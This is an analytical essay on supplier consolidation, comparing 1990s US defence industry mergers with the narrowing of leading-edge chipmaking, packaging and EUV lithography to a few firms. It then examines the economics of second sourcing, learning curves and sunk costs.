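Mullins, a former adviser to the deputy secretary of defence, argues that the industry would have consolidated without the dinner. The paper's most striking evidence is an estimate that the number of companies supplying goods to the Pentagon in key sectors fell by 68 per cent, from 118,489 in 1982 to 38,007 in 1987. Defence spending rose for most of that period, so if the estimate is right, neither budget cuts nor Perry can have caused the fall.

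The estimate comes from *Deterrence in Decay*, a 1989 CSIS study, and Mullins takes it from the Pentagon's official history of weapons buying. Mullins does not explain how the study counted suppliers, and the count may be misleading. According to Greenfield and Brady, the Pentagon's main contract database recorded only contract actions above a minimum value, which was $10,000 until the early 1980s and $25,000 from 1983. If the study used this database or one like it, many small suppliers would have dropped out of the count without losing any business. The effect could be large, because when the Pentagon lowered the minimum to $2,500 in 2005, the number of recorded actions rose within a year from just under 700,000 to well over 1.3 million.

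Some of the fall was probably real. Mullins also reports that half of American shipyards closed and the industry lost 30 per cent of its skilled workers after the government ended a subsidy that had covered half the cost difference between American and foreign yards. But any loss of small suppliers in the 1980s was separate from the mergers among the largest contractors. Greenfield and Brady find that the four biggest received an average of 17.7 per cent of Pentagon contract money from the 1960s to the 1980s and 18.5 per cent in 1990. Their share then rose to 28.1 per cent by 1999, in the same decade as the dinner.

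### Did defence mergers follow the economy?

Hensel tested whether defence mergers followed military spending or the general merger boom. The data cover 1992 to 2004 and come from Mergerstat, a company that tracks acquisitions. Hensel used correlation coefficients to compare the annual number and value of mergers among makers of aircraft, missiles and tanks with mergers in the rest of the economy and with Pentagon spending. The coefficient runs from −1, when two series move in exactly opposite directions, to 1, when they move together.

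| Defence mergers measured by | Mergers in the rest of the economy | Procurement spending, same year | Procurement spending, previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.65 | −0.36 | −0.61 |
| Dollar value | 0.94 | −0.38 | −0.39 |

Hensel concluded that economic growth, the stock market and fear of being left behind had mattered more than the end of the Cold War. Merger counts do not support so firm a ranking. Companies need time to arrange a merger, so the previous year's procurement is the fairer comparison, and its correlation of −0.61 is almost as strong as the correlation of 0.65. With only 13 years of data, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the strength of either correlation runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.9.

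The correlation for dollar value, 0.94, looks much stronger, but it depends on a single year. In Hensel's table of growth rates, the value of mergers in the wider economy rises by 833 per cent in 2000 and falls by 95 per cent in 2001, although the number of mergers rose by only 3 per cent in 2000. These swings look like an error in the data. Defence mergers also have a very high value in 2000, and one extreme year shared by both series is enough to produce a high correlation. Rebuilding both series from the published growth rates reproduces the 0.94, but without 2000 the correlation drops to about 0.28. Greenfield and Brady also report that Mergerstat listed no value for just over half of the defence deals it recorded between 1992 and 2006.

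Another drawback of counting mergers is that the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta counts the same as the purchase of a small parts maker. Hensel's growth rates imply 29 defence mergers in 1992, 16 in 1993, 10 in 1995 and 51 in both 1998 and 1999. So the number fell while Perry was pressing companies to merge, and it peaked when most of the large combinations were complete. Defence mergers and mergers in the wider economy are correlated over the whole period, but they moved in opposite directions between 1992 and 1995, the years that matter most to the argument about the dinner. Defence mergers fell by about two-thirds in those years, while mergers in the wider economy rose by 38 per cent.

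### A direct test of the policy

Greenfield and Brady used a longer record and tried to measure the effect of policy separately. They set out to explain the share of Pentagon contract money that went to the four largest contractors in each year from 1962 to 2006:

share = constant + *b*₁ × last year's share + *b*₂ × last year's defence budget + *b*₃ × policy + *b*₄ × number of mergers in the economy + *b*₅ × time trend

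The policy variable is 1 from 1993 to 1997, when the Pentagon was promoting mergers, and 0 in all other years. Its estimated effect was not statistically significant. In the preferred version of the model, which omits the policy variable, a smaller defence budget and more mergers in the wider economy were each associated with a larger share for the top four contractors. Both were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a fairly weak standard.

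The estimated effect of policy was not statistically significant, but the test cannot distinguish between a policy that did nothing and one that accounted for much of the rise in the top four's share. The estimate was an extra 0.8 of a percentage point a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −1 to 2.6 points. Because some 60 per cent of any change carried over into the next year, five years at 0.8 would have added almost 2 points to the top four's share by 1997. Five years at the upper end of the range would have added about 6, when the actual rise from 1990 to 1999 was under 10. In the version that included policy, the budget was not significant either, which suggests that 45 years of data containing one large merger wave are too few to separate the effects of policy and the budget.

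The same economists tried another method in *Competing Explanations of U.S. Defense Industry Consolidation in the 1990s* (Brady and Greenfield, 2009), a working paper that became a journal article in 2010. They looked for structural breaks (dates at which the statistical behaviour of a series changes) in data on the defence industry, defence spending, other sectors and the whole economy. The defence data showed breaks in the early 1980s and throughout the 1990s, at roughly the same times as changes elsewhere. They concluded that economy-wide forces had driven the consolidation, largely independently of the Pentagon's change of policy. Mullins relies on this work to claim that the mergers would have happened even without official approval.

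The early 1980s breaks show that the industry was changing before Perry took office. The 1990s breaks are harder to interpret because the merger boom, the budget cuts and the new policy overlapped. A break in 1994, for example, could fit any of them.

### Whether policy changed the speed or the extent

The evidence for the defence budget as a cause is stronger than Hensel's ranking suggests. According to figures cited by the Department of Defense, the yearly value of defence mergers fell by more than half once budgets grew after 2001. Some of that drop may reflect the end of the 1990s stock market boom. But Greenfield and Brady found that after 2003, when defence budgets and economy-wide mergers were both rising, the top four's share stayed below its peak. The general rise in mergers was not enough to keep concentration growing once the Pentagon had more money to spend.

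Greenfield and Brady point out, however, that earlier budget cuts had not produced a comparable wave of mergers. They suggest that the 1990s were unusual because the defence industry was depressed while the wider economy was booming. Contractors had too little work, and the stock market made acquisitions easier to finance. If they are right, Perry's speech was not necessary for the mergers, though it may have brought some forward. Mullins concedes this, and adds that official encouragement helped some companies avoid warranted antitrust challenges.

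The government's influence is easier to see in individual decisions than in yearly totals. Antitrust officials obstructed the GE Aerospace purchase until the Pentagon intervened. Raytheon had to sell some divisions before it could complete its purchases, and Northrop Grumman is still independent because the government went to court. Officials could have refused earlier mergers too, so policy affected how far consolidation went, even if the budget and the merger boom gave companies their reason to merge.

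The Pentagon would have lost some suppliers even if the government had refused every merger. Procurement spending had fallen by two-thirds, so some companies would have closed their defence businesses for lack of orders. Perry said at the time that he expected contractors to go out of business. Chip designers also lost most of their leading-edge foundries without mergers.

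## How leading-edge chipmaking and packaging narrowed to TSMC

In 1999, when 180 nm was the newest process node, about 25 companies could make leading-edge logic chips, which process data. By the end of 2018, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel were still developing new nodes. No buyer had urged the others to drop out, and the world was buying more chips than ever.

### Counting the makers at each node

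WikiChip's *Technology Node*, a page on a chip reference site, lists the companies that had a logic chip factory at each node. The table shows the number of companies listed, using WikiChip's year for each node. The two 2018 figures come from other sources and count the companies that were developing the newest node.

| Process node | Year | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
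| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| 7 nm | Early 2018 | 4 |
| 7 nm | Late 2018 | 3 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 |

In March 2018, *Leading Edge Logic Comparison* (Jones, 2018) listed GlobalFoundries, Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the four leading-edge chipmakers. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) also counts four, then three after GlobalFoundries dropped out that August. The newsletter *Chip Wars* gives a similar overall decline, from over 25 companies in the 1990s to three.

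The early totals are slightly too high because WikiChip includes HLMC, a Chinese foundry founded in 2010, and SkyWater, which took over a Cypress factory in 2017 and so appears alongside Cypress at 180 and 130 nm. Leaving both out lowers the first five figures to 25, 18, 13, 13 and 9. Such lists are also hard to compile. The OECD found that one commercial database of factories omitted the 4, 5 and 7 nm processes that Samsung advertised. For the newest nodes, however, the sources agree on which companies make the chips.

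Some of the early losses came from mergers. Hitachi and Mitsubishi appear separately at 180 nm, but in 2003 they combined their logic businesses as Renesas, which later absorbed NEC's chip business. Most of the other companies kept their names and older factories but did not build a factory for the next node.

People in the industry predicted this narrowing. When 45 and 32 nm were the newest nodes, Semiconductor Digest reported a forecast that at most ten companies would be at the leading edge within about five years. In 2012 Intel told its investors that by 2016 only Samsung, TSMC and Intel would make enough logic chips to justify the newest factories. According to Flamm, this forecast was wrong for two years because Intel had overlooked GlobalFoundries.

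### Why each node needed more volume

The WTO's *From Fabless to Fabs Everywhere?* puts the cost of a leading-edge factory at about $200 million in 1983 and well over $20 billion in the early 2020s, with as much again to run it for ten years. ICLE (2026), a summary from the International Center for Law & Economics, gives $10–20 billion. The owner pays most of the construction cost whether the factory is full or half empty. Suppose a $20 billion factory can process 50,000 wafers a month. Over ten years, its construction and equipment would cost about $3,300 per wafer if it ran full and $6,700 if it ran half full. The owner also has to commit the money years before it knows how many chips customers will want or how many of the chips it makes will work.

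A foundry can fill a leading-edge factory with orders from dozens of chip designers, and when one customer's sales fall another's may rise, while a company that makes only its own chips has to fill the factory with its own products. This gave TSMC an advantage over companies such as Texas Instruments, which kept its older factories but stopped investing in the leading edge. The last company in Europe to leave the leading edge was STMicroelectronics, which announced in 2015 that it would rely on foundries for its future advanced chips.

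But pooling orders does not spread every cost. Each design needs its own set of photomasks, the plates that carry the pattern a lithography machine prints. Flamm reports that a set cost $450,000–700,000 at 130 nm in 2001 and $10–18 million at 14 nm. Over a run of 5,000 wafers, a 14 nm set adds $2,000–3,600 to the cost of each wafer. Over 500 wafers, it adds $20,000–36,000, at least twice Flamm's estimate of the cost of producing the wafer itself. The cost of designing an advanced chip also rose, from under $30 million at 90 nm to $270 million at 16/14 nm.

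Designers with small orders stayed on older nodes, so each new node had fewer customers to share the cost of the factory. Even Nvidia and AMD skipped 20/22 nm for their graphics chips, and waited five years after introducing 28 nm products before moving to a new node. One reason was that new nodes no longer reliably made each transistor cheaper, as they had until about 2012. A Samsung marketing director said in 2015 that cost per transistor had gone up at 14 nm.

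The customers who did move paid more per wafer, which helped to finance the next node. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that TSMC's revenue per wafer rose 13 per cent between 2014 and 2019, while GlobalFoundries' fell 2 per cent, UMC's 14 per cent and SMIC's 19 per cent. Newer wafers also cost more to make, so higher revenue doesn't necessarily mean higher profit, but the figures fit the idea that a foundry which stops at 12 or 14 nm has less and less to spend on catching up. By 2022, 7 and 5 nm chips brought in more than half of TSMC's sales, according to the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

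### IBM and GlobalFoundries

AMD's co-founder Jerry Sanders boasted in 1991 that "real men have fabs", meaning chip factories. In 2009 AMD gave up its own fabs, which became GlobalFoundries with money from the government of Abu Dhabi. The new company soon added Chartered, a foundry in Singapore. In 2015 it took over IBM's chip business, which IBM had agreed to pay it $1.5 billion to take.

GlobalFoundries was put together much as the big defence contractors were, from businesses whose owners could no longer keep them going alone. For a while it looked as if the extra scale might be enough. In October 2017 its executives told reporters touring its New York State factory that the plant would be making 7 nm chips, at least in small numbers, by the end of 2018. The company was then finishing installing its first EUV machine, according to IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip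 Development*.

On 27 August 2018 GlobalFoundries put its 7 nm programme on hold indefinitely and announced job cuts. It gave a commercial reason, that fewer designers were moving to the newest nodes because they wanted more use out of what they had already spent on each one (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that demand for 14/16 nm was half that for 28 nm, and that demand for 7 nm might be only half that for 14/16 nm. He expected two-thirds of the foundry market to still be at 12 nm or above in 2022.

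Caulfield's forecast held up quite well, even though a company explaining a retreat has an interest in making the lost market look small. TSMC had 58 per cent of foundry revenue in late 2023, according to the American Economic Liberties Project (2024), an antitrust campaign group. If its share was similar in 2022, its 7 and 5 nm chips made up about 30 per cent of the market, which leaves roughly two-thirds for older nodes once Samsung's advanced chips are counted. The forecast omitted that TSMC would get nearly all of the remaining third.

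AMD announced the same day, in a statement published by SemiWiki, that TSMC would make its 7 nm products. Communications of the ACM pointed out that AMD was already using TSMC for many of them, so GlobalFoundries may have been losing its most important customer before it gave up on 7 nm. The orders went to TSMC and helped fill its factories. GlobalFoundries had no buyer for its 7 nm work, but it could stop without one. It moved its engineers to other projects, kept making 14 and 12 nm chips for AMD, and set up a subsidiary for custom chips that was free to use other foundries at 7 nm and below.

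### How Intel lost its lead

A lack of scale cannot explain why Intel fell behind, since it shipped perhaps 300–400 million processors in 2014 and had the longest production runs in the industry. It had also been ahead technically. Jones (2015), in *Who Needs to Lead at the 14, 10 and 7nm nodes*, recalls that Intel introduced a new set of transistor materials at 45 nm in 2007 and that the rest of the industry did not follow until about 2010. *From the Front Lines* (2013), in the newsletter The Chip Insider, described Intel as the only independent company left that both designed and made leading-edge logic chips.

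Intel had introduced a new node roughly every two years since the late 1990s. It launched 14 nm in 2014 but had problems with its 10 nm process, and in August 2018 it postponed volume production until late 2019, more than five years after the 14 nm launch. Node names differ between companies, and Intel's 10 nm is roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7 nm, which was already in Apple's phones in 2018. In July 2020 Intel admitted that its next node would also be late. The first products did not go on sale until December 2023, after Intel had renamed the process Intel 4.

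ICLE argues that each node is a fresh contest, in which a laggard can overtake the leader. Intel's decline supports this and shows that the biggest producer does not always keep winning. But since 2018 the lead has changed hands only among companies already at the leading edge, and none that left has returned. High costs explain why only three companies remained, but designers of AI chips came to depend on TSMC as much because of Intel's mistakes as because of those costs.

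For the comparison with defence, it matters that leading-edge chipmaking had narrowed to three companies before AI chips became a large market. Orders for phone and personal computer chips paid for most of TSMC's rise, so Nvidia and its competitors inherited an already dominant supplier when demand for AI took off. Even in 2024 and 2025, the four main American designers of AI chips used only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

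### Packaging becomes a second bottleneck

AI created a new dependence in packaging. In 2011, long before there was much demand for it, TSMC introduced CoWoS, a packaging technology that densely connects processor and memory. Phone makers can do without such dense connections, but designers of AI accelerators cannot, so AI companies had to compete with one another for a small amount of specialised capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. They could get more processor wafers by outbidding phone makers, but to get more packaging they had to wait for TSMC to add capacity. That capacity grew from about 10,000 wafers a month in 2022 to nearly 70,000 in 2025, according to 华尔街见闻.

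The original version, now called CoWoS-S, lays the processor and memory on a single sheet of silicon. TSMC makes the wiring in this sheet with the same kind of lithography it uses for chips, which can print an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at a time. A bigger sheet needs several exposures that line up exactly. It is also more likely to contain a defect, and it tends to warp because silicon expands less than the base beneath it when the package heats up. The silicon sheet alone can account for more than half the cost of packaging.

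These problems became serious as designers added memory. CoWoS-S can hold two processor chips and eight stacks of HBM, according to the TrendForce research that 蘇 cites, and that is still enough for some accelerators, such as Microsoft's Maia 200. Nvidia and AMD needed more room and moved to CoWoS-L. It puts small silicon bridges only where chips exchange a lot of data, and uses cheaper organic material for the rest of the interposer. A defect then spoils one small bridge, and the package can grow without needing a single huge piece of silicon. (A third version, CoWoS-R, has no silicon in the interposer at all. Nvidia uses it for a general-purpose processor.)

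In 2026 TSMC is making packages 5.5 times the area of a single exposure, and more than 98 per cent of them work. For 2028 it plans packages 14 times the area of a single exposure, or about 12,000 mm² (a square 11 cm on each side), with 20 stacks of memory. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for only three silicon sheets that big, and about half the wafer would be wasted, which helps explain why TSMC stopped trying to make the interposer in one piece.

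Doing both fabrication and packaging helps TSMC keep customers for each. A designer needs processor wafers before it can use CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging technology, and TSMC already has those wafers and knows how it made them. If the finished unit fails, the designer can deal with TSMC alone instead of settling a dispute between a foundry and a packaging firm. A rival packaging firm has to persuade TSMC's customers to send their wafers elsewhere, and a rival foundry has to offer packaging too or find a partner that does.

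There is no good measure of this effect's strength, and customers can buy chipmaking and packaging separately when capacity is short. AMD relies mainly on the packaging companies ASE and Amkor for its next server processor, and Google plans to use Intel's EMIB packaging. But a designer that changes its packager still needs a chipmaker, and nearly all leading-edge AI chips come from TSMC, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026. The main exception is Huawei, which lost access to TSMC under American export controls and supplied about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025 through a separate manufacturing chain.

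Fabrication may again become a tighter constraint than packaging. UBS expects cloud AI products to take 72 per cent of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2027, up from 35 per cent in 2026, while Apple's share falls from 38 to 14 per cent. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that AI has given chip designers a new reason to pay for costlier nodes after transistors stopped getting cheaper. If so, AI companies are replacing phone makers as the customers who finance TSMC's next node.

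### How ASML became the only maker of EUV machines

ASML's monopoly came about differently, in that a merger removed a competitor. In the late 1990s, a group of American chipmakers led by Intel paid US national laboratories to work on EUV. ASML, then a growing Dutch maker of lithography machines, and Silicon Valley Group, the main American maker, were both allowed to join. ASML bought Silicon Valley Group in 2001. The US government reviewed the sale on national security grounds and approved it with conditions.

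ASML's other two rivals, Nikon and Canon, dominated lithography in the 1980s. Both worked on EUV but stopped before selling a machine for mass production, and only ASML sells equipment for the finest patterns. Nikon and Canon still sell equipment for coarser patterns, which is why CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes essential lithography equipment as a Dutch and Japanese business.

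ASML's customers paid for part of EUV's development. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23 per cent of ASML for about €3.9 billion and promised another €1.4 billion over five years for research on EUV and on machines for larger wafers, which never arrived. The next year ASML bought the American company Cymer, which gave it control of the light source, the part that was delaying EUV machines. Chipmakers began using EUV in production in 2018 and 2019, when a machine cost around $180 million, according to *The Fab*, an online history of the industry. The newest kind can cost more than $400 million.

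Competing chipmakers thus jointly funded a machine that only one company would sell them. This was a reasonable choice, since none could develop EUV alone and funding two versions would have cost far more. The Pentagon's restructuring payments of the 1990s also helped suppliers consolidate, but they helped pay for plant closures and layoffs, whereas the chipmakers' money helped create a new product.

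Blocking ASML's 2001 takeover of Silicon Valley Group would probably not have left the world with two makers of EUV machines. Silicon Valley Group was much smaller than ASML, which needed 17 more years and its customers' money to finish developing the machines. Nikon and Canon were larger than Silicon Valley Group and still gave up on EUV. ASML's purchase of Cymer did not change the number of machine makers, because Cymer supplied parts to lithography companies and did not compete with ASML.

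### A different route to few suppliers

In both industries, the number of companies that could survive depended on how much customers would spend compared with what it cost each company to stay in business. American defence procurement spending fell by two-thirds while contractors still had to pay for their factories and design teams. In chips, spending rose, but the cost of staying at the leading edge rose faster than the number of customers willing to use it, so high entry costs led to similar consolidation.

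Another explanation, from the American Economic Liberties Project, is that American companies left manufacturing because of financial pressure to avoid large capital spending. If so, shareholder impatience mattered as much as technology. This may explain some of the exits, and IBM's willingness to pay to get rid of its factories fits the argument. But GlobalFoundries belonged to an Abu Dhabi state investment fund when it gave up 7 nm, and companies in Japan and Europe with quite different owners dropped out too. The only factor common to all the exits was the rising cost of each node.

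Mergers played a much smaller part than in defence. TSMC took over two smaller Taiwanese chipmakers in 2000, but since then it has grown mainly by building factories. The larger combinations, such as Renesas and GlobalFoundries, joined companies that were already struggling to keep up. An antitrust agency could have stopped IBM from transferring its chip business to GlobalFoundries but could not have made IBM build a 7 nm factory.

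The chip market also had no buyer in the Pentagon's position. IDA, which produced the earlier study of competition for weapons, cites an estimate that the Defense Department accounts for less than 1 per cent of the chip market. In 2018 no single customer could have kept GlobalFoundries at the leading edge by threatening to withhold orders, and AMD, which had the most to lose, moved its orders to TSMC.

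## Why a single supplier is hard to replace

When GlobalFoundries gave up its 7 nm process in 2018, AMD could send its orders to TSMC, which already had its own. A buyer with only one supplier has no such alternative. Someone has to pay for a new factory, and its staff have to learn to make the product. The buyer then has to test the result and may have to change its own design. If the original supplier has been the only producer for years, it also employs most of the people with the right skills. Any of these obstacles can lock the buyer in, and their relative size decides whether a second source is worth having.

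### Investment that a company cannot recover

An established supplier's spending on its factory and development work is a sunk cost, meaning that the supplier cannot recover the money by leaving the market. It will keep selling as long as the price covers its running costs, but a newcomer will invest only if it expects prices high enough to repay the investment. This protects the established supplier, which can respond to a challenger by cutting its price too low for the challenger to recover its investment.

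Most of the sunk cost in chipmaking is equipment. Miao (2024), in *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions*, puts equipment, including upkeep and facilities, at an average of 84 per cent of the cost of TSMC's wafers. The cost of equipping a factory of a given size rises about 26 per cent with each node, which compounds to roughly eightfold between 90 nm and 3 nm. Wafer prices drop quickly after a node's launch, but the cost of building capacity for that node does not, so a latecomer spends as much as the leader did and earns less. Foundries also find it hard to skip nodes. Over 90 per cent of their upgrades since 2003 were by a single node. UMC jumped from 28 nm to 14 nm, but it never had much capacity at 14 nm and closed the line after several quarters.

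Research is a smaller obstacle. Miao estimates that a lagging foundry pays only 22 per cent of what the leader pays for the same advance, because it can learn from the leader.

A larger market might be expected to attract more suppliers, but the economist John Sutton showed why it may not. Sutton, in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, distinguished exogenous sunk costs, which technology fixes, from endogenous ones, which companies choose in order to make their products more attractive than their rivals'. In a standard version of the theory, identical companies choose how much to produce and customers spend a fixed total, *S*. If each company must sink an amount *F* to enter, the number that can break even is:

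*n* = √(*S* / *F*)

With $90 billion of sales and an entry cost of $10 billion, the market supports three companies. If sales quadruple and the entry cost stays the same, it supports six. But if companies respond to the larger market by spending four times as much on better products, the market still supports only three, and if they spend nine times as much, it supports two.

According to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), Sutton's first book dealt mainly with advertising by food companies, and a second extended the approach to technology. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested the theory on a wider range of markets and confirmed most of its predictions, including that the minimum level of concentration falls more slowly as a market grows if sunk costs are endogenous. Leading-edge chipmaking fits this pattern well, because foundries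 compete by spending more on each node. The theory may also help explain why higher defence spending after 2001 brought back so few weapons makers, if the money went into more advanced weapons instead of additional programmes.

With weapons, however, the buyer usually pays for development. The Pentagon does not have to persuade a new supplier to risk billions of its own money, but it does have to pay for development of a second product. It spent about $3 billion on an alternative F-35 fighter engine that never entered production.

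### Learning by doing

Aircraft engineers noticed in the 1930s that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time total output doubled. Chips show a similar learning curve, mainly because a larger share of them work as the manufacturer gains experience. When a memory chip first goes into production, as many as 90 per cent of those made may be faulty, and later the figure can fall below 10 per cent.

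Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured the effect for DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992. Unit cost fell by an average of 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, with a range of 10 to 27 per cent across chip generations. The data did not include costs, so Irwin and Klenow inferred them from prices and market shares, using a model of how the companies competed.

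They also found that a company learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. This gives the established supplier an advantage, but a smaller one than if rivals learned nothing from it. If a newcomer started with a third of the leader's experience, on a 20 per cent learning curve its first chips would cost about 42 per cent more than the leader's. That is a serious handicap, but a determined buyer or government could cover the extra cost.

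The advantage lasts only if enough experience carries over to the next product. Irwin and Klenow found little carry-over between generations of DRAM, so each new generation gave other companies a fresh chance. For foundries, however, Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues found in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024) that experience with one node also lowered costs on others. They estimated a learning rate of about 22 per cent from data for 2004 to 2019. If they are right, TSMC's long experience with older nodes helps it at the newest. But their data identified only the country where a foundry made each wafer, and they modelled each country as a single company. Some of what looks like learning within one firm could therefore have come from other firms in the same country.

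Goldberg and colleagues also found large knowledge spillovers between countries, partly because later entrants started at lower prices than the pioneers had. They warn that companies may pass on this knowledge deliberately, through licences and joint research, and can also withhold it. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* found that even when a company moves its own process to another site, it loses some of the knowledge gained while developing it, because that knowledge is specific to the original site.

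### Qualification and redesign

Even if a second supplier's product works well, the buyer may have to change other equipment and procedures to use it. In the 1980s the US Air Force began buying engines from General Electric (GE) for the F-16 fighter, which until then had used only engines from Pratt & Whitney. The GE engine could use more air, so later aircraft built for it had a larger intake. The Air Force also had to flight-test the F-16 with the new engine, train mechanics on both engines and stock two sets of spare parts.

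A chip designer faces the same problem when it changes foundry. Each foundry has its own design rules and library of tested circuit blocks, so a layout drawn for TSMC will not work at Samsung or Intel. The designer keeps the chip's logic but has to redo much of the physical layout, buy a new set of photomasks and test the result. Moving an existing design costs less than the $270 million that Flamm gives for a new one at 16/14 nm. If the move cost $100 million, it would add $10,000 per wafer to an order of 10,000 wafers, but only $1,000 per wafer to an order of 100,000.

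The buyer may also have to accept poor early output. Goldberg and colleagues cite a contract in which TSMC promised one customer that at least 65 per cent of the chips on its first 300 wafers would work. The customer bore the loss from failures of up to 35 per cent.

### Skills lost when production stops

Manufacturers can lose production experience, though learning curves usually ignore this loss. The economist Lanier Benkard studied records from Lockheed's L-1011, an airliner whose production rate rose and fell sharply. Benkard estimated in 2000 that only about 61 per cent of the company's experience at the start of a year remained at the end, as workers left or moved to other jobs. If each doubling of experience cuts costs by 20 per cent, a one-year stoppage would then raise the cost of the next aircraft by 17 per cent, and a two-year stoppage by 37 per cent.

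This makes it expensive to keep a former supplier in reserve. A missile maker that lost a contract five years ago may still own its building, but by Benkard's estimate it would have less than a tenth of its experience left. Design teams face longer gaps than production lines. After Lockheed Martin won the F-35 contract in October 2001, the Pentagon did not award another fighter development contract until March 2025, when it chose Boeing to build the F-47.

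Chipmakers seldom stop production altogether, but a company that stops developing new nodes falls behind its rivals in learning to use new equipment and methods. This may be one reason companies that leave the leading edge rarely return.

Forgetting can also weaken an established supplier, whose cost advantage shrinks if orders fall and it lays off workers. A buyer might therefore find it easier to bring in a competitor after a slump, although it would also have the fewest orders to offer then.

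### What it costs to split an order

Engineers describe a 20 per cent learning rate as an 80 per cent curve, because each doubling of output leaves unit cost at 80 per cent of its previous level. The cost of the *n*th unit is:

cost of unit *n* = cost of first unit × *n*^(−0.322)

The exponent is the logarithm of 0.8 to base 2. For a large order, average cost also falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of output. If a buyer divides the order equally between two new producers, each makes half as many units, so average cost is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 times a single producer's. If the two producers sell at cost, the buyer saves money only if the sole supplier would have charged more than 25 per cent above its own cost. If each sells at 10 per cent above cost, the sole supplier's markup has to exceed 37.5 per cent.

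The penalty depends heavily on the learning rate.

| Learning rate | Where it comes from | Extra cost of an equal split |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Lowest DRAM estimate | 11% |
| 20% | Average for DRAM | 25% |
| 22% | Foundries | 28% |
| 27% | Highest DRAM estimate | 37% |

Qualifying a second producer adds a fixed cost, which matters less for a large order. Suppose one producer could make 1,000 missiles at an average cost of $1 million each and would charge 40 per cent above cost. Two producers would sell at cost, but qualifying the second would cost $300 million. The table shows the total bill in millions of dollars.

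| Missiles ordered | Sole supplier | Two suppliers, before qualification | Two suppliers, with qualification | Saving from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,400 | 1,250 | 1,550 | −150 |
| 2,000 | 2,240 | 2,000 | 2,300 | −60 |
| 4,000 | 3,584 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 84 |
| 8,000 | 5,734 | 5,120 | 5,420 | 314 |

The second source starts to pay for itself at an order of about 2,800 missiles. If the sole supplier's markup were 25 per cent or less, no order would be large enough for the second source to pay for itself.

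Starting the second producer late raises the cost further. If the first supplier has already built 1,000 missiles and the buyer splits the next 1,000 equally, those missiles cost 57 per cent more than if the first supplier had built them all, because the newcomer begins at the top of the learning curve while the experienced firm gives up half its work. If the newcomer could start with a third of the first supplier's experience, the extra cost would fall to about 21 per cent. The buyer therefore gains a great deal by making the first supplier hand over drawings and train its rival.

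The arithmetic is different for a chip designer, because a foundry learns from all its customers' orders. Suppose a customer that accounts for a tenth of a foundry's output at a node moves all its business to a new foundry. The first foundry's unit cost rises by only 3 or 4 per cent. If the new foundry has no other customers and cannot learn from other companies, it has a ninth of the first foundry's experience and about twice its unit cost. A single designer that moves therefore bears most of the extra cost, and the new foundry's later customers benefit from the experience it gained on that designer's orders. The Pentagon places most or all of the orders for an American missile, so it bears the whole cost of splitting them between suppliers but also gets the whole benefit.

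These calculations leave out the value of a spare factory in an emergency. They also leave out any effect of competition on the suppliers' efficiency, although a company that fears losing orders may find savings it would not otherwise have looked for. CSBA's *The Effects of Competition on Defense Acquisitions*, a 2012 analysis by a Washington defence think tank, has the same limits and covers only the costs of development and purchase. It concludes that competition has to save enough to outweigh both the extra development cost and the higher unit cost of a divided order. Some ways of dividing an order even lead companies to bid higher, because a firm that is sure of a good share whatever it charges has little reason to cut its price.

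### What the buyer does not know

The missile example assumes that the buyer knows the supplier's costs. In practice the developer knows them much better than the Pentagon does and has a reason to exaggerate them.

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (Anton and Yao, 1987) models a developer that builds some of the weapons under a government contract, then bids against a second source to build the rest. The early production gives the developer a head start on the learning curve, so it can win the auction at a price just below its rival's cost and keep the difference between that price and its own lower cost. The second source limits the price, but less tightly the longer the developer has been producing alone.

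In Anton and Yao's model, the government can also buy an older or different weapon at higher cost. They worked out which contracts would lead the developer to reveal its true costs while keeping what the government pays as low as possible. Under those contracts, if the developer reports high costs, the government buys the alternative instead of the new weapon. That threat discourages the developer from exaggerating its costs, but it works only if the government has an acceptable alternative. A designer of AI accelerators that needs a leading-edge process may not have one.

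Riordan and Sappington (1989), in *Second Sourcing*, were more sceptical, finding that a second source is "often of limited value" and in many cases leaves society worse off than sole sourcing. Production profits are the developer's reward for a good design, and a company that expects to share them with a rival has less reason to invest in it. The government might pay less for a given missile design, but the design itself might be worse or costlier to produce.

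The answer also depends on whether the buyer will need to choose again. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* considers two rounds of buying, with learning and a cost of entry. If the buyer gives the whole first order to the cheaper firm, the loser may be too far behind to compete in the second round. Giving the weaker firm part of the first order costs more initially but can lower the expected total cost over both rounds. This is a good argument for splitting chip orders, since a designer returns to the foundries for every new generation, but a weaker one for splitting orders for a fighter that the Pentagon replaces once in several decades.

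### Why a monopolist may invite a rival

Sometimes the original supplier wants a second source. *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment* (Farrell and Gallini, 1988) explains why. Suppose a computer maker has to spend $10 million adapting its product to a new chip, and the chips it needs would then be worth $25 million to it. Once it has spent the money, a monopolist could charge up to $25 million for the chips, leaving the computer maker $10 million worse off. The computer maker foresees this and does not adopt the chip. A promise of low prices will not convince it, because the monopolist would gain by breaking the promise later.

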